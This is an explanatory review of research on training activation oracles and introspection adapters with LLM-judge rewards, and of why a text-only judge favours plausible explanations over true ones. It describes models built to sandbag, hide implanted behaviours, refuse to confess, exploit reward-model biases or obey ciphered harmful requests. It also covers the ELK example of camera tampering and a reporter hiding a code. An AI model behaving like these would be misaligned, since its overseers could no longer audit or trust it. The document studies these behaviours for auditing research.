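# Using LLM judges to reward explanations of a model's internal states

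## What does it mean to train a model to explain activations?

A large language model reads text as tokens, each a word or part of a word, and passes them through a stack of layers. Each layer computes a long list of numbers, called an activation, for every token. Qwen3-8B, a fairly small model whose weights anyone can download, has 36 layers, each of which produces 4,096 numbers per token. Any information the model has extracted from the text so far must be in these numbers, because the later layers have no other input. But people cannot read an activation, which looks like random decimals when printed out.

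Researchers have several older tools for interpreting activations. A linear probe is a small classifier trained to detect one property, such as whether a sentence is true. The logit lens treats a mid-layer activation as if it came from the last layer and lists the words the model would then output. A newer approach is to train a second language model, here called an explainer, to take activations from the model under study (the target model) and describe their contents in ordinary language.

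The hard part is grading the explanations. Training has to reward the true ones, but often nobody knows which those are, and a trained explainer nearly always produces a fluent answer, true or not.

### How an activation oracle works

An activation oracle is an explainer that answers questions about given activations. *Activation Oracles* (Karvonen, Chua et al., 2025) describes the method that most later work follows and illustrates it with the game Taboo. Another team had fine-tuned models (trained them further on a narrow set of examples) to hint at a secret word without ever saying it. In the illustration, the secret word is "tree".

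The researchers first run the Taboo model on a prompt that does not contain the secret word. One of their prompts was "This is a demand, not a request. What is the word?", and the model replies without revealing it. While the model processes the prompt, they copy its activations from a layer about halfway up. They can take the activations at every token, or only the one at the marker that opens the assistant's turn, just before the model replies.

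Next they write a prompt for the oracle. It names the layer that the activations came from, then has one placeholder token (a question mark) for each activation, then a question: "What is the secret word in this text?" The oracle processes this prompt as ordinary text through its first two layers. At that point the software adds the target model's activations to the oracle's own, one at each placeholder:

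$$h' = h + \|h\| \cdot \frac{v}{\|v\|}$$

Here $h$ is the oracle's activation at the placeholder, $v$ is the activation from the target model, and the double bars mean the length of a vector. The formula rescales $v$ to the length of $h$ before adding it, so the oracle receives the direction of the target's activation but not its length. Karvonen and colleagues first tried replacing $h$, as earlier work had done, but switched to adding because the numbers at the placeholders grew about 100,000-fold during training.

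After the injection, the oracle generates its answer token by token, like any other language model. In the illustration, the answer is "tree".

This can work because the oracle starts as a copy of the target model, so its activations have the same size and, presumably, much the same meaning. The researchers then fine-tune the copy with LoRA, which trains a small set of added weights and leaves the original ones unchanged. For the Taboo test, they copied the model before it was trained to play the game, and the oracle had not been trained on any activations from a Taboo model. It still named the secret word 21% of the time, compared with 4% for the best earlier interpretability method.

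### Where the training answers come from

Karvonen and colleagues trained their oracles by supervised learning. Each example pairs an input with a target answer, and training adjusts the weights to make the tokens of that answer more probable. This requires having the right answers before training starts. No one can look at a vector and write down what it contains, so the answers have to come from the text that produced it. *From Correlation to Cause* (2026) describes oracles as trained on questions "whose answers are known from the source context".

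The original training data has about a million examples of three kinds. In 600,000 of them, the oracle receives activations from a passage and has to predict the words just before or just after. These examples are easy to make because the passage itself supplies the answer. Another 336,000 are yes-or-no questions adapted from existing datasets. For example, the target model reads "The city of Paris is in Italy", the question is whether the statement is true, and the answer is "No". The remaining 64,000 come from an earlier dataset, LatentQA. In these, the target model is instructed to behave in some way, such as talking like a pirate, and the questions are about that behaviour. A language model that could see the instructions wrote the answers.

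All of these labels are facts about a text, so the label for the Paris sentence is correct whether or not the target model's activation encodes that the sentence is false. Bauer, De Schamphelaere and colleagues (2026), in *Building Better Activation Oracles*, suspect that this gap between label and activation does harm in practice. Many LatentQA questions are about details of a long prompt that may not be retrievable from the activations, and an oracle that has to answer anyway learns to guess. It may also learn text inversion, which means recovering the surrounding text from the activation and answering from that text alone. Such an oracle can score well even though its answers give the user no information beyond what is in the text.

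To fix this, they changed where the questions come from. They gave a language model the target model's written reasoning and had it split the reasoning in two, then write a question about the second part. The oracle gets activations only from the first part. The question should be hard to answer from the words of the first part but plausibly answerable from its activations, which may already contain information about what the target model writes next. Replacing LatentQA with this dataset raised the oracle's score on the team's own benchmark from 0.244 to 0.310 (adjusted for chance), the largest single gain among their changes. The answers still come from text, in this case the second part of the reasoning.

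### From known answers to rewards

Known answers work best for closed questions. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) describes asking an oracle whether a model believes it is in evaluation or in deployment. Limiting the answer to two words keeps the oracle from rambling or inventing details. The researchers compare the scores the oracle gives the two words, and they ask the question with the words in both orders in case the oracle favours the one it read last.

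But an oracle's main attraction is that it can take open questions, such as why a model is about to abandon a line of reasoning, and its answers to these are much worse. Bauer and colleagues set out to fix hallucination, where the oracle asserts something false, and vagueness, where it says something too generic for any finding to contradict. Karvonen and colleagues had already noted that their oracle often answers when its confidence is low, because its training didn't teach it to express uncertainty.

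More supervised data helps only when someone can write the correct answers, and nobody knows them for open questions about a model's reasoning. Judging an answer looks easier than writing a correct one, so the natural next step is to have the oracle produce several answers, score them, and train it towards those that score well. This is reinforcement learning, which Karvonen and colleagues named as possible future work and Bauer and colleagues later tried, with disappointing results.

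Having people assign the scores is slow and expensive, so an LLM judge usually does it instead. This is a language model that reads an output, usually with some context and a rubric (a written list of criteria), and returns a score or picks the better of two outputs. How reliable its judgments are depends on the information it is given. Karvonen and colleagues used a judge to grade guesses about what a model had been fine-tuned on, and since they had done the fine-tuning themselves, they could give it the correct answer. Open-ended explanations have no correct answer on hand to grade against. The judge typically gets the text that the target model was reading, the question and the oracle's answer. It cannot use the activation itself, because an ordinary language model cannot take another model's activation vector as input.

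Two training methods turn the judge's verdicts into changes in the oracle. The first is GRPO, short for Group Relative Policy Optimization. The oracle writes several answers to the same question about the same activations, and the judge scores each one. GRPO then computes an "advantage" for each answer, which *Klear-Reasoner* (2025) writes as

$$A_j = \frac{R_j - \mu}{\sigma}$$

where $R_j$ is the score of answer $j$, and $\mu$ and $\sigma$ are the mean and the standard deviation of the scores in the group. Suppose that the oracle writes four answers and the judge gives them 10, 4, 4 and 2 points. The mean is 5. The answers differ from it by 5, −1, −1 and −3, which makes the standard deviation 3.

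| Answer | Judge's score | Advantage |
|---|---|---|
| A | 10 | +1.67 |
| B | 4 | −0.33 |
| C | 4 | −0.33 |
| D | 2 | −1.00 |

Training now makes the tokens of answer A more probable and those of the other three less probable, in proportion to the advantages and with a limit on how much one update can change. The advantages depend only on how the scores within the group compare. If the judge had given 1, 0.4, 0.4 and 0.2 points, the advantages would be the same. If it had given all four answers the same score, every difference from the mean would be zero and the oracle would learn nothing from the group. The calculation also doesn't include whether an answer is true. If answer A is a vivid invention that the judge scored well, its advantage is still +1.67.

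The other method is DPO, or Direct Preference Optimization, which needs only pairs of answers, one preferred and one rejected. Before DPO, the standard procedure was to collect human preferences, train a separate reward model to imitate them, and then run reinforcement learning against that model. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, showed that a single classification-style loss can do the same job without the separate model. For one pair, the loss is

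$$L = -\log \sigma\big(\beta\,[\,g(y_w) - g(y_l)\,]\big), \qquad g(y) = \log \pi_\theta(y \mid x) - \log \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)$$

In this formula, $x$ is the input (for an oracle, the activations and the question), $y_w$ is the preferred answer and $y_l$ is the rejected one. $\pi_\theta(y \mid x)$ is the probability that the oracle being trained assigns to answer $y$, and $\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)$ is the probability that a frozen copy of the oracle from before training assigns to it. So $g(y)$ is positive if training has made the answer more likely and negative if it has made it less likely. The constant $\beta$ sets how strongly the loss responds to a departure from the frozen copy. Here $\sigma$ is the logistic function, which maps any number to a value between 0 and 1 (in the GRPO formula, $\sigma$ is the standard deviation).

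At the start the oracle and its frozen copy are identical, so $g$ is zero for both answers and the loss is 0.69. If training doubles the probability of the preferred answer and halves that of the rejected one, then with $\beta$ at 0.1 the loss falls to about 0.63. The loss falls when the preferred answer becomes more likely relative to the rejected one than it was at the start. In the original setting, people chose the preferred answer. When a judge chooses instead, its choice is the only information about quality in the loss, so DPO cannot discount a pair that the judge ranked wrongly.

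### Three questions a reward might ask

"Good explanation" can mean at least three things, and a reward may measure one of them while its designers hope for another.

A reward might measure whether the explanation fits the text. If the target model is reading a film review and the oracle reports a question about tax law, anyone who reads the review can tell that something has gone wrong.

Training might instead reward explanations that match the activation, meaning that the vector carries the information the oracle reports. People want this from an explainer, but it is harder to define than it sounds. Anthropic's summary of the oracle work describes a model that has picked up several clues about a user without ever concluding that the user is Irish. An oracle trained to predict demographics might combine the clues itself and answer "Irish", even though the activation contains only the clues.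 An oracle can also miss information that is in the activation. *When Activation Oracles Learn Not to Read* (2026) distinguishes what an activation represents from what an oracle manages to put into words, so an oracle's failure to mention a concept is weak evidence that the concept is absent.

A reward could also measure whether the explanation is useful to a reader. One way to define this is whether it helps someone predict what the model will do on related inputs. *Self-CTRL* (2026), which trains models to explain their own behaviour, adopts this standard and gives the example of a model's explanation that it refuses prompts if and only if they contain the word "bomb". This would be a poor policy, but the explanation, if accurate, would still be useful because it would help a reader predict where the model will refuse too much or too little.

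These qualities do not have to improve together. *Understanding Confabulation and Rethinking Reconstruction in Activation Explanations* (2026) tracked several of them while training natural language autoencoders, a kind of explainer that is rewarded when a second model can reconstruct the activation from the explanation. During training, the explanations became more useful for prediction, but they also came to contain more invented content and more writing defects.

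A judge that has only the text and the explanation can answer the question about fit to the text, though it can make mistakes. It can partly answer the question about usefulness, since it can see whether an explanation is clear, specific and on topic, but it cannot check whether the predictions come true unless it is also shown what the target model went on to do. It cannot answer the question about the activation, because the activation depends on the target model's weights as well as the text, and the judge does not have the weights. In the Taboo case, the secret is in those weights.

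Suppose such a judge grades the oracle's answers about the Taboo model. It sees a demand for a word and a reply that reveals nothing about it. One answer says the secret word is "tree" and another says it is "moon". The text contains no evidence for either, so the judge can only guess between them. A third answer, saying that the model is declining to reveal a word, would fit the text better than both.

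## What happened when an LLM judge supplied the reward?

Bauer and colleagues ran the most direct test of this idea, described in a short appendix to their work on activation oracles. They had already raised the oracle's score on their benchmark to 0.435 through four combined changes: a new question dataset, training text written by the target model, activations from five layers instead of one, and a stronger injection. But the oracle still hallucinated often, and its score for giving specific answers had risen to only 0.205 (where 0 is chance). They hoped that training on a judge's verdicts would reduce both faults and make the oracle better at following instructions.

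### DPO and GRPO on an activation oracle

For DPO, the judge labelled the oracle's outputs as good or bad. Training was hard to stabilise and often ended in mode collapse, where the oracle gives the same few answers regardless of the activations it receives. The researchers also struggled to get correct labels from the judge, even with an explicit rubric, but they do not show that the wrong labels caused the collapse. The training settings may have contributed, since the researchers warn elsewhere that changing the learning rate or LoRA size can destabilise an oracle's training.

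Reducing hallucination and reducing vagueness can also conflict. The team had already seen this in supervised training, where their new dataset made the oracle more specific but its measured hallucination at first got worse, probably because errors are easier to detect in specific claims. A judge that cannot check the specifics favours safe generalities if it penalises hallucination, and invented details if it penalises vagueness.

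The team also tried reinforcement learning, using a variant of GRPO that leaves out the division by the standard deviation. The judge's rubric had five items:

- The answer passes the "swap test", meaning that it changes when the oracle gets activations from a meaningfully different context.
- It is specific and falsifiable.
- It adds some meaningful insight.
- It is not obviously wrong.
- The oracle is following its instructions.

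A false answer can meet all five criteria. Only the fourth is about truth, and it is easy to meet. The wrong answer "moon" about the Taboo model meets it because the prompt gives no hint of the secret word. That answer is also specific and falsifiable, would be informative if true, and does what the question asked. It can even pass the swap test, as long as the oracle names a different word when given other activations.

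In an informal account of the project, Bauer and colleagues said that none of this led to significant gains. In the paper, they say that reinforcement learning improved some evaluations and made others worse, and that they are not confident the resulting oracle is more useful to researchers. Both accounts could be true if the gains and losses roughly cancelled out. But the team published no scores for either experiment and does not say which evaluations improved or worsened, so readers cannot tell whether the changes were small or were large in opposite directions. Some of the evaluations also rely on LLM judges, which the team calls noisy on open-ended answers. A better score for specificity, for example, might partly reflect the judge's preferences.

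The researchers also doubt their implementation, because they had little time to tune it. They still consider reinforcement learning promising. They identify the judge as the main bottleneck because it has to reliably separate good answers from bad ones, and theirs did not.

Another of their experiments supports this diagnosis, at least for the Taboo game. The oracle named the secret word correctly in 46.6% of its answers. The team then drew ten answers per item and kept only the items where at least eight agreed. This left 19.4% of the items, and 94.3% of the answers to those were right. The answers to the other items varied much more. A judge that knew the secret word could have picked out any correct answers among the samples, and training could have reinforced them.

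### Introspection adapters

Bauer and colleagues had taken the idea of a DPO stage from *Introspection Adapters* (2026), where it worked. In that project, Shenoy, Yang and colleagues trained language models to report behaviours they had picked up in fine-tuning. An introspection adapter is a LoRA that researchers attach to a fine-tuned model. Unlike an activation oracle, it doesn't require copying activations from one model into another. The researchers ask the fine-tuned model whether it has any unusual habits and read its answer.

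To get training data, the researchers fine-tuned hundreds of copies of one base model, usually Llama 3.3 70B, to have specific behaviours. One copy mentions tidal pools in any context, another adds errors when a user asks it to fix spelling, and another plays down fire risks. Because the researchers chose each behaviour, they had a correct description of it. They then trained a single adapter across many of these copies so that any copy would describe its own behaviour when the adapter was attached.

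This first stage was supervised learning on 90% of the behaviours. For DPO, the team attached the adapter to models with the remaining 10%, collected their self-reports and had an LLM judge score each report from 1 to 10. The judge's prompt put the correct description next to the adapter's report and asked how well they matched. It also included worked examples, such as these (to sandbag is to underperform on purpose):

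| Correct description | Adapter's report | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Gives very long answers where short ones would do | Has issues with response length | 8 |
| Sandbags on number theory | Sandbags on maths | 7 |
| Withholds information when users might harm animals | Tries to be helpful and accurate | 3 |
| Compares everything to tidal marshes | Opens by calling the task urgent | 1 |

The judge needed no information about the model's weights or activations to do this, because it only had to compare two short descriptions. That is much easier than deciding whether an unsupported claim about a model is true. The known answer also removes the conflict between specificity and accuracy. A generic report gets 3 or 4 points and an invented one gets 1 or 2, so a report has to be both specific and correct to score well.

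The researchers then built pairs for DPO. The preferred report had to score at least 7, and the rejected one at least 2 points lower. They also added the true description as a candidate with a score of 10, and descriptions of unrelated behaviours as candidates with a score of 1.

For example, suppose the adapter gives three reports about a model that score 8, 7 and 3. Adding the true description and one unrelated description makes five candidates and ten possible pairs, of which eight qualify. The reports that scored 8 and 7 are too close, and neither the report that scored 3 nor the unrelated description, which scored 1, is good enough to prefer. The required gap gives some protection against noise, because the judge can be off by a point on both reports without reversing their order. When the true description is paired with an unrelated one, the ranking does not depend on the judge.

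### What the adapters achieved

The main test was AuditBench, a set of 56 models, each with one of 14 concerning behaviours, such as flattery or a hidden geopolitical loyalty. Its creators had also trained the models not to confess. An AI agent investigated each model with one or more tools and submitted ten guesses about the hidden behaviour. With the introspection adapter, the agent succeeded 59% of the time, compared with 53% for the next-best method. The best method that examines the model's internals, an activation oracle, reached 44%, according to Shenoy and colleagues' summary. These results date from April 2026, and *LoRAcles* (2026), which trains language models to answer questions about a LoRA's weights, has since achieved the best result on AuditBench.

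The agent succeeds on this benchmark if one of its ten guesses is correct, so the other nine can be wrong without lowering its score. The adapter's reports are therefore useful as leads, even if many of them are wrong.

The adapter also worked on some models unlike those it was trained on. Nine models had learned to comply with harmful requests written in a cipher while behaving normally in plain English. Using the adapter's reports, a summarising model identified this behaviour at least once for seven of the nine. Another model had learned 52 behaviours that exploit the biases of a reward model. The adapter's answers to 100 questions revealed 16 of them, but never revealed that their aim was to get a high score from the reward model.

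None of these figures isolates the effect of DPO. To measure it, Shenoy and colleagues trained two 70-billion-parameter adapters on the same seven categories of behaviour and the same number of models, one with supervised learning alone and one with DPO as a final stage. They asked the models a fixed set of direct questions and measured how often the answers correctly described the implanted behaviour. DPO raised this rate in every comparison, most on AuditBench and on models whose harmful behaviour was mixed with harmless distractions.

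The researchers think DPO helped by suppressing hallucinated reports. But the rate they measured counts only true positives, so it cannot show what the adapter does when a model has nothing to report. They also mention that DPO may have helped by replacing some of the later part of supervised training, which was perhaps doing little good. Adapters trained with supervised learning on only 40% of the behaviours performed no worse on AuditBench.

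*WaXup* (Boëlle, Dixon and Ramé, 2026) provides some evidence for this second explanation. The researchers used supervised learning alone to train adapters on 520 of Shenoy and colleagues' models, built on the smaller Qwen3-14B. The adapters soon memorised these models. Performance on AuditBench peaked after about 300 steps, when each model had appeared about 18 times, and then fell slightly. Averaging the weights of two fine-tuned models and training the adapter to describe both behaviours raised the peak rate of correct reports by 4.7 percentage points, without preference training. So memorisation explains at least part of the weakness of supervised training, and a judge's preferences are not the only way to fix it. Boëlle and colleagues suggest combining weight averaging with preference training, but nobody has done so yet.

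False positives remained a problem after DPO. When the researchers attached an adapter to a model with no implanted behaviour, the adapter tended to report behaviours from its training set, especially with the original base model. In a test for sandbagging, an adapter trained with DPO claimed sandbagging in 33.0% of its answers about two models that do sandbag and in 15.8% of its answers about AuditBench models, which do not. Even for the true sandbaggers, it usually got the details wrong, describing a password that unlocks good performance, as in its training examples.

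### DPO on activations, with the source text as the answer

*Faithful Activation Verbalization* (Zhao, He and colleagues, 2026) used DPO to train a model to read activations. This example is useful because introspection adapters and activation oracles do different jobs. The explainer gets the activation at the last token of a short text and tries to write out that text. The task is explicitly text inversion, so the judge can check the explainer's output against the original.

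The explainer first trained on the original texts with supervised learning. It then generated eight reconstructions per activation, and each was scored. A language model used only the reconstruction to answer one question about the gist of the text and one about a detail, and a judge compared the answers with the source text. A simple rule also rewarded reconstructions that had the same names and numbers as the source. DPO then trained the explainer on pairs of high- and low-scoring reconstructions.

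Training with an LLM judge worked well. For activations from Llama-3.1-8B, an explainer built on Qwen3-4B improved from 0.389 to 0.472 after one round of DPO and to 0.624 after four, while the best competing method scored 0.492. In a separate experiment, fine-tuning an explainer on the preferred reconstructions alone produced almost no gain, which suggests that most of the improvement came from the contrast with the rejected ones. The explainer also avoided collapse, giving different inputs the same output in fewer than 1% of cases.

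However, the share of outputs made up largely of repeated phrases rose from 1.5% to 36.6% over the four rounds. When the researchers rewarded only the gist, the explainer got better at both gist and detail questions but worse at reproducing names and numbers. Qwen3-32B both supplied the rewards and graded the main test, so some of the measured gain may come from the explainer learning what that model scores highly.

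Another model and some fixed rules graded a test on new kinds of text, and the results were mixed. On one-sentence summaries of patient notes, four rounds of DPO raised the score for the patient's main complaint from 0.38 to 0.51. But the explainer's accuracy on the patient's sex fell from 96% to 70%, the same as a model given no information about the patient. Zhao and colleagues suggest that their rewards rarely covered such attributes. So even when there is source text to check against, a reward preserves accuracy only on the details its questions cover.

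### What can the comparison tell us?

In both projects where DPO helped, the judge could compare each output with a known answer. The rubric in Bauer and colleagues' experiment included no such comparison, and the results were poor. This contrast fits their view that the judge was the bottleneck but doesn't prove it, because the projects differ in many other ways.

One difference between the tasks is their difficulty. Fine-tuning builds an implanted behaviour into the weights, where it persists, and getting a model to report it seems easy. In a test on Qwen3-14B, Shenoy and colleagues more than doubled the rate of correct self-reports by training one vector added at a single layer. But the reason a model is about to abandon a line of reasoning may exist only briefly and be spread over many tokens, so an oracle might struggle to report it however good the reward was.

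The models also differed in size. Bauer and colleagues used an 8-billion-parameter model, while the main introspection adapters used a 70-billion-parameter one. Shenoy and colleagues consider scale the most important of their improvements over earlier work. With supervised learning alone, the rate of correct reports on behaviours held out from training rose from 37.7% for a 0.6-billion-parameter model to 77.3% for a 14-billion-parameter one. But size cannot fully explain the difference in results, because Zhao and colleagues got gains from DPO even with a 0.6-billion-parameter explainer.

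Shenoy and colleagues also built their preference data differently, putting true descriptions directly into the pairs. Their comparison with supervised learning does not separate the effect of those pairs from the effect of the judge's scores, so most of the benefit may have come from the pairs that needed no judge.

A controlled experiment would train the same oracle twice on the same questions, once with a judge that sees the correct answer and once with a judge that does not. None of the three projects did this. Bauer and colleagues' conversational dataset would suit such an experiment because its questions come with answers taken from the target model's later reasoning.

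## Why can a judge not tell a true explanation from a plausible one?

In the Taboo case, a better rubric or a more capable judge would not help choose between "tree" and "moon", because the answer is not in the text. The same is true of any fact about a model's internal state that cannot be inferred from the text.

### The highest-scoring answer depends only on the text

Let $C$ be the text that the judge can see, $h$ the activation and $e$ the explanation. The judge's score is $r(C, e)$, which does not include $h$. Two target models can produce different activations from the same text, as a Taboo model and the model it was made from do. An explainer that reads the activations can then give different explanations. Write $\pi(e \mid C)$ for how often it gives explanation $e$ for text $C$, averaged over the activations. Its average reward on that text satisfies

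$$\sum_e \pi(e \mid C)\, r(C, e) \;\le\; \max_e r(C, e)$$

because an average cannot exceed the largest value in it. An explainer that always gives the highest-scoring explanation for the text reaches this maximum, and all it needs from the activation is the text. So an explainer that ignores the rest of the hidden state can earn at least as much as one that reads it.

If the judge's scores vary from run to run, the argument holds for their average. It also holds for the swap test in the rubric that Bauer and colleagues used. That test involves two contexts, so the score depends on two texts and two answers, but still not on the activations.

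The argument depends on the assumptions that the judge has no information about the activation beyond the text and that the explainer can work out the text from the activation. The second assumption is needed because an activation oracle does not receive the text itself.

The conclusion is about the explainer that would earn the most reward, which training may not produce. Training might start from an explainer that already reads activations fairly well and never find the text-only strategy. But the reward does not discourage that strategy.

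### An example with numbers

Suppose that every question has two possible answers, such as whether or not the target model believes it is being tested. The text suggests the right answer 80% of the time, and the judge approves whichever answer the text suggests. One explainer reads the activation and is right 95% of the time, whether or not the text is misleading. Another guesses from the text. In 100 cases, they would do as follows:

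| | Text suggests the right answer (80 cases) | Text suggests the wrong answer (20 cases) | Total right | Total approved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Activation reader | 76 right and approved, 4 wrong and rejected | 19 right and rejected, 1 wrong and approved | 95 | 77 |
| Text guesser | 80 right and approved | 20 wrong and approved | 80 | 100 |

The judge rejects 19 of the reader's correct answers. An explainer is most useful in these cases, because anyone relying on the text would get them wrong.

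The judge approves a fraction $0.2 + 0.6a$ of the explanations from a reader with accuracy $a$. This fraction increases with accuracy, so training against this judge could improve a poor reader for a while. Going from 60% to 95% accuracy would raise its approval rate from 56% to 77%. But a perfect reader would get only 80% approval, while guessing from the text gets 100%.

The judge in this example is crude, but a careful one would have the same problem. Suppose a careful judge scores each answer by its probability given the text, so that the suggested answer gets 0.8 and the other gets 0.2. These probabilities are correct on the evidence the judge has. Guessing from the text still gets the highest average score, at 0.80, compared with 0.66 for the 95% reader and 0.68 for a perfect reader.

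A judge could give both answers the same score instead of guessing. That would remove the penalty for reading the activation, but it would also leave GRPO with no training signal, because GRPO relies on differences between scores in a group. If the judge also scored style or detail, training would reinforce whichever answer did better on those.

### Can an explainer recover the text?

The text-only strategy is a form of text inversion, and there is a theoretical reason to think activations contain enough information for it. In *Language Models are Injective and Hence Invertible*, Nikolaou, Mencattini and colleagues (2025) proved that if a standard transformer language model's weights start from random values, different prompts produce different activations at the last token with probability one. In principle, the last activation therefore identifies the whole prompt. The researchers also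 found no two prompts with the same activation in billions of comparisons on six models.

Recovering the prompt in practice is harder. Nikolaou and colleagues' algorithm works from left to right. At each position, it runs the target model on one candidate token after another until it finds the one that produces the observed activation. It needs the activations at every position, and the researchers leave efficient recovery from only the last position's activation to future work. *Recovering Input Text from Hidden States* (2026) also describes the problem as having a single correct answer that is difficult to compute efficiently. An activation oracle cannot run this kind of search, because it just receives the activations and generates an answer.

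An explainer can make a good guess without the exact text. Li, Ceballos Arroyo and colleagues (2025), in *Do Activation Verbalization Methods Convey Privileged Information?*, tested how well a model could answer questions from an imperfect reconstruction of the text. They trained one model on 8.8 million passages to reconstruct text from activations. They then gave its reconstructions to an ordinary language model, which never received any activations, and asked it questions such as what a country's currency is.

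With activations from every token, this two-step procedure averaged 64% accuracy over six kinds of question. LIT, an explainer that is trained on the LatentQA dataset and reads the activations directly, also averaged 64%. Reconstructions from a single activation were less accurate, and so were the answers based on them. The result shows that LIT could have reached its score by text inversion, though not that it did. The score is therefore not evidence that LIT reads anything more than the input text.

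Li and colleagues also built a test in which guessing gives the wrong answer. They fine-tuned target models on biographies of invented people. In one version, each person's country, favourite food and other attributes fitted their name. In another, the researchers shuffled the attributes. When LIT read the models' activations, it named the right country for 72% of people in the first version and 3% in the second. In the shuffled version, its answers matched the original attributes better than the ones the target model had learned, apparently because it was relying on its own associations with the names.

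LIT did not learn to do this from a judge, but a judge that saw only the name and the answer would probably have approved it. The experiments used models of about 8 billion parameters, and larger or better-trained explainers may do better.

The question can also give an explainer something to guess from. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) investigated why an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes replied in Russian to English prompts. Their explainer, which receives no question, described the user as a native Russian speaker well before the reply. They consider this stronger evidence than a "yes" from an oracle asked whether the model thought the user was Russian, because the oracle could guess a plausible answer.

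If the explainer can recover only part of the text from the activations, a judge's reward encourages it to read them more closely. But the reward is for learning more about the text, so training would favour better text inversion.

### What a judge can still reject

A judge that has the text can reject claims that contradict it or are unrelated to it. Bauer and colleagues check for such errors in their benchmark, such as confusing a problem about ice cubes with one about hen houses. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues describe an oracle that was asked about a model's answer to a query on bypassing electronic locks and invented a rationale about making brand names memorable. A competent judge would give both errors low scores, and training on those scores could make such errors rarer.

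Fraser-Taliente and colleagues used a language model in this way to measure confabulation in natural language autoencoders. The language model extracted each explanation's claims about the input text and checked them against that text. One explanation of a passage about Korean historical records named a chronicle that the passage did not mention. Claims about a passage's theme matched the text more often than claims about specific details. The researchers note that these results cover only claims about the text, not claims about the internal states of the model being explained.

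So the failure is limited to facts the text leaves open. The judge may be reliable on everything else, but a user who has the text can check those claims too. Training could also make the remaining errors harder to notice. When an oracle mixes up ice cubes and hen houses, the user has a clear reason to distrust it. Training it never to contradict the text would remove that warning sign, even if its claims about hidden states became no more accurate.

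Showing the judge more text, such as what the target model wrote next, lets it check more claims. It still can't tell whether a claim is true or merely plausible if the longer text doesn't settle the question.

### Eliciting latent knowledge

*Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021) describes an older form of this problem, in which people do the judging instead of language models. In its hypothetical example, an AI system guards a diamond in a vault. The system considers long sequences of actions that are too complicated for people to follow, and a prediction model forecasts what the vault's camera will show after each sequence. People rate the forecasts, and the system carries out actions whose predicted results look good. But some actions would tamper with the camera so that it still shows the diamond after the diamond is gone.

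To forecast the footage correctly, the prediction model must represent the tampering somewhere in its computation. Christiano and colleagues therefore propose training a "reporter" that has access to this computation and answers questions such as whether the diamond is still in the room. The obvious training data comes from simple cases, where people watching the video can be confident of the answer. Two very different reporters would do equally well on it:

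- The direct translator works out what the prediction model represents and puts it into human terms.
- The human simulator works out what a person would believe after seeing the video and the actions, and says that.

A reporter that translates the model's internal state and a human simulator, which predicts what a person would conclude from the video, both give the right answer in every simple case. They therefore have the same training loss, and it is unclear which one training would find. They differ only when the video misleads people, which is when the reporter is needed. If the people who label the data make mistakes, the human simulator has the lower loss because it reproduces those mistakes.

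The text guesser in the numerical example is a human simulator, with a judge in place of the person and the visible text in place of the video. Christiano and colleagues mostly set labelling mistakes aside and assume that people label only the cases they understand. The text guesser's training conditions are worse, because a judge that scores open questions about hidden states will routinely make such mistakes. Its reward therefore favours the simulator from the start.

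Their method is also deliberately pessimistic. They reject a training strategy as soon as they can describe one plausible situation in which it fails, however unlikely. This shows that a strategy is not guaranteed to work, but not how often ordinary training would produce a human simulator.

One reply is to collect better labels. Someone could operate the vault, tamper with the camera in ways that would fool an observer, and then label the data truthfully. A reporter that simulates the observer would get these cases wrong. Christiano and colleagues answer that training might instead produce a reporter that simulates a more thorough person, who checks for every trick a human could think of but would still miss tampering that no human would understand. This objection is weaker for a secret word trained into a model's weights, because even the most careful reading of the prompt would not reveal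 the word.

Other replies try to make the reward favour the direct translator. The Alignment Research Center ran a contest for such ideas in early 2022, received 197 proposals and awarded $274,000. *ELK prize results* describes the main approaches and a way each could fail.

One approach was to reward reporters whose answers change when the prediction model's internal state changes. The human simulator should fail this test, since it gives the same answer whenever the video is the same. But a reporter could use the internal state as a random seed to pick one of several stories that fit the video. Its answers would then vary with the state without describing it.

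Another approach was to train several reporters and require them to agree. This helps only if some of them are direct translators, because human simulators can agree with one another too. A third approach was to reward answers that help a second AI guess the prediction model's activations, but a reporter could hide a code in its wording. Natural language autoencoders, which came later, use a closely related reward.

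*Evaluation-Conditioned Training* (2026) proposes training a model on judgments of varying quality and telling it how good the oversight is each time. In deployment, the model would be told that the evaluator is ideal. The Alignment Research Center had considered a similar idea in its contest and objected that the model would learn to imitate the evaluators in its training data, and might behave badly when told that the evaluator is better than any of those.

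Other research uses no labels and looks for truth in the model's own representations. Contrast-Consistent Search, a well-known method, trains a probe to give opposite outputs for a statement and its negation. *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models* (2025) reports that a newer method can match or exceed human supervision on a range of tasks.

Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues (2026), in *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation*, argue that the usual test datasets make unsupervised elicitation methods look too good, because truth is often the most prominent feature in them. They built datasets where another feature is more prominent. In one, a character in the prompt agrees with one of two solutions to a maths problem, regardless of which is correct. In another, political statements differ in both accuracy and political leaning. Most methods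 picked up the more prominent feature, even when the prompt asked for the other one. None was reliable, and combining methods helped only partly. The researchers say human beliefs may also be more prominent than truth, and a probe that found those beliefs instead of truth would amount to a human simulator.

### How accurate are judges when the text is enough?

So far we have assumed that the judge makes the best use of the text. Real judges fall short of this even on tasks where the text contains everything they need.

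Judging whether a summary is accurate is one such task, since the judge has both the summary and the original. *Explanation-Guided Distillation for Human-Aligned LLM-Judges* (Ghari, Peters and colleagues, 2026) compared judges' scores with human ratings of accuracy. The rank correlation, which is 1 when two rankings agree completely and 0 when they are unrelated, was 0.34 for Qwen-3-VL-32B, 0.44 for GPT-OSS-120B and 0.46 for Claude Sonnet 4.5. The paper's own evaluator, trained on human ratings, reached 0.48. Some of the disagreement comes from noise in the human ratings, and newer models may do better.

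A larger judge does not always help much. *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* (Yang, Hou and Yang, 2026) compared Qwen3 judges from 1.7 billion to 32 billion parameters on four datasets. Only the step from 1.7 to 4 billion brought a robust gain over the next smaller model. Stronger judges were less biased towards longer answers and answers in a particular position, but the biases did not disappear.

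Yang and colleagues also found that sampling several verdicts from a judge adds little when its errors are correlated. For claims about activations, different judges' errors would probably be correlated too, because the same text would mislead them all. Collecting more examples does not solve this either. *Ask Which, Not How Good* (2026) shows that disagreement between judges adds an error to benchmark scores that stays the same size however many test items researchers collect.

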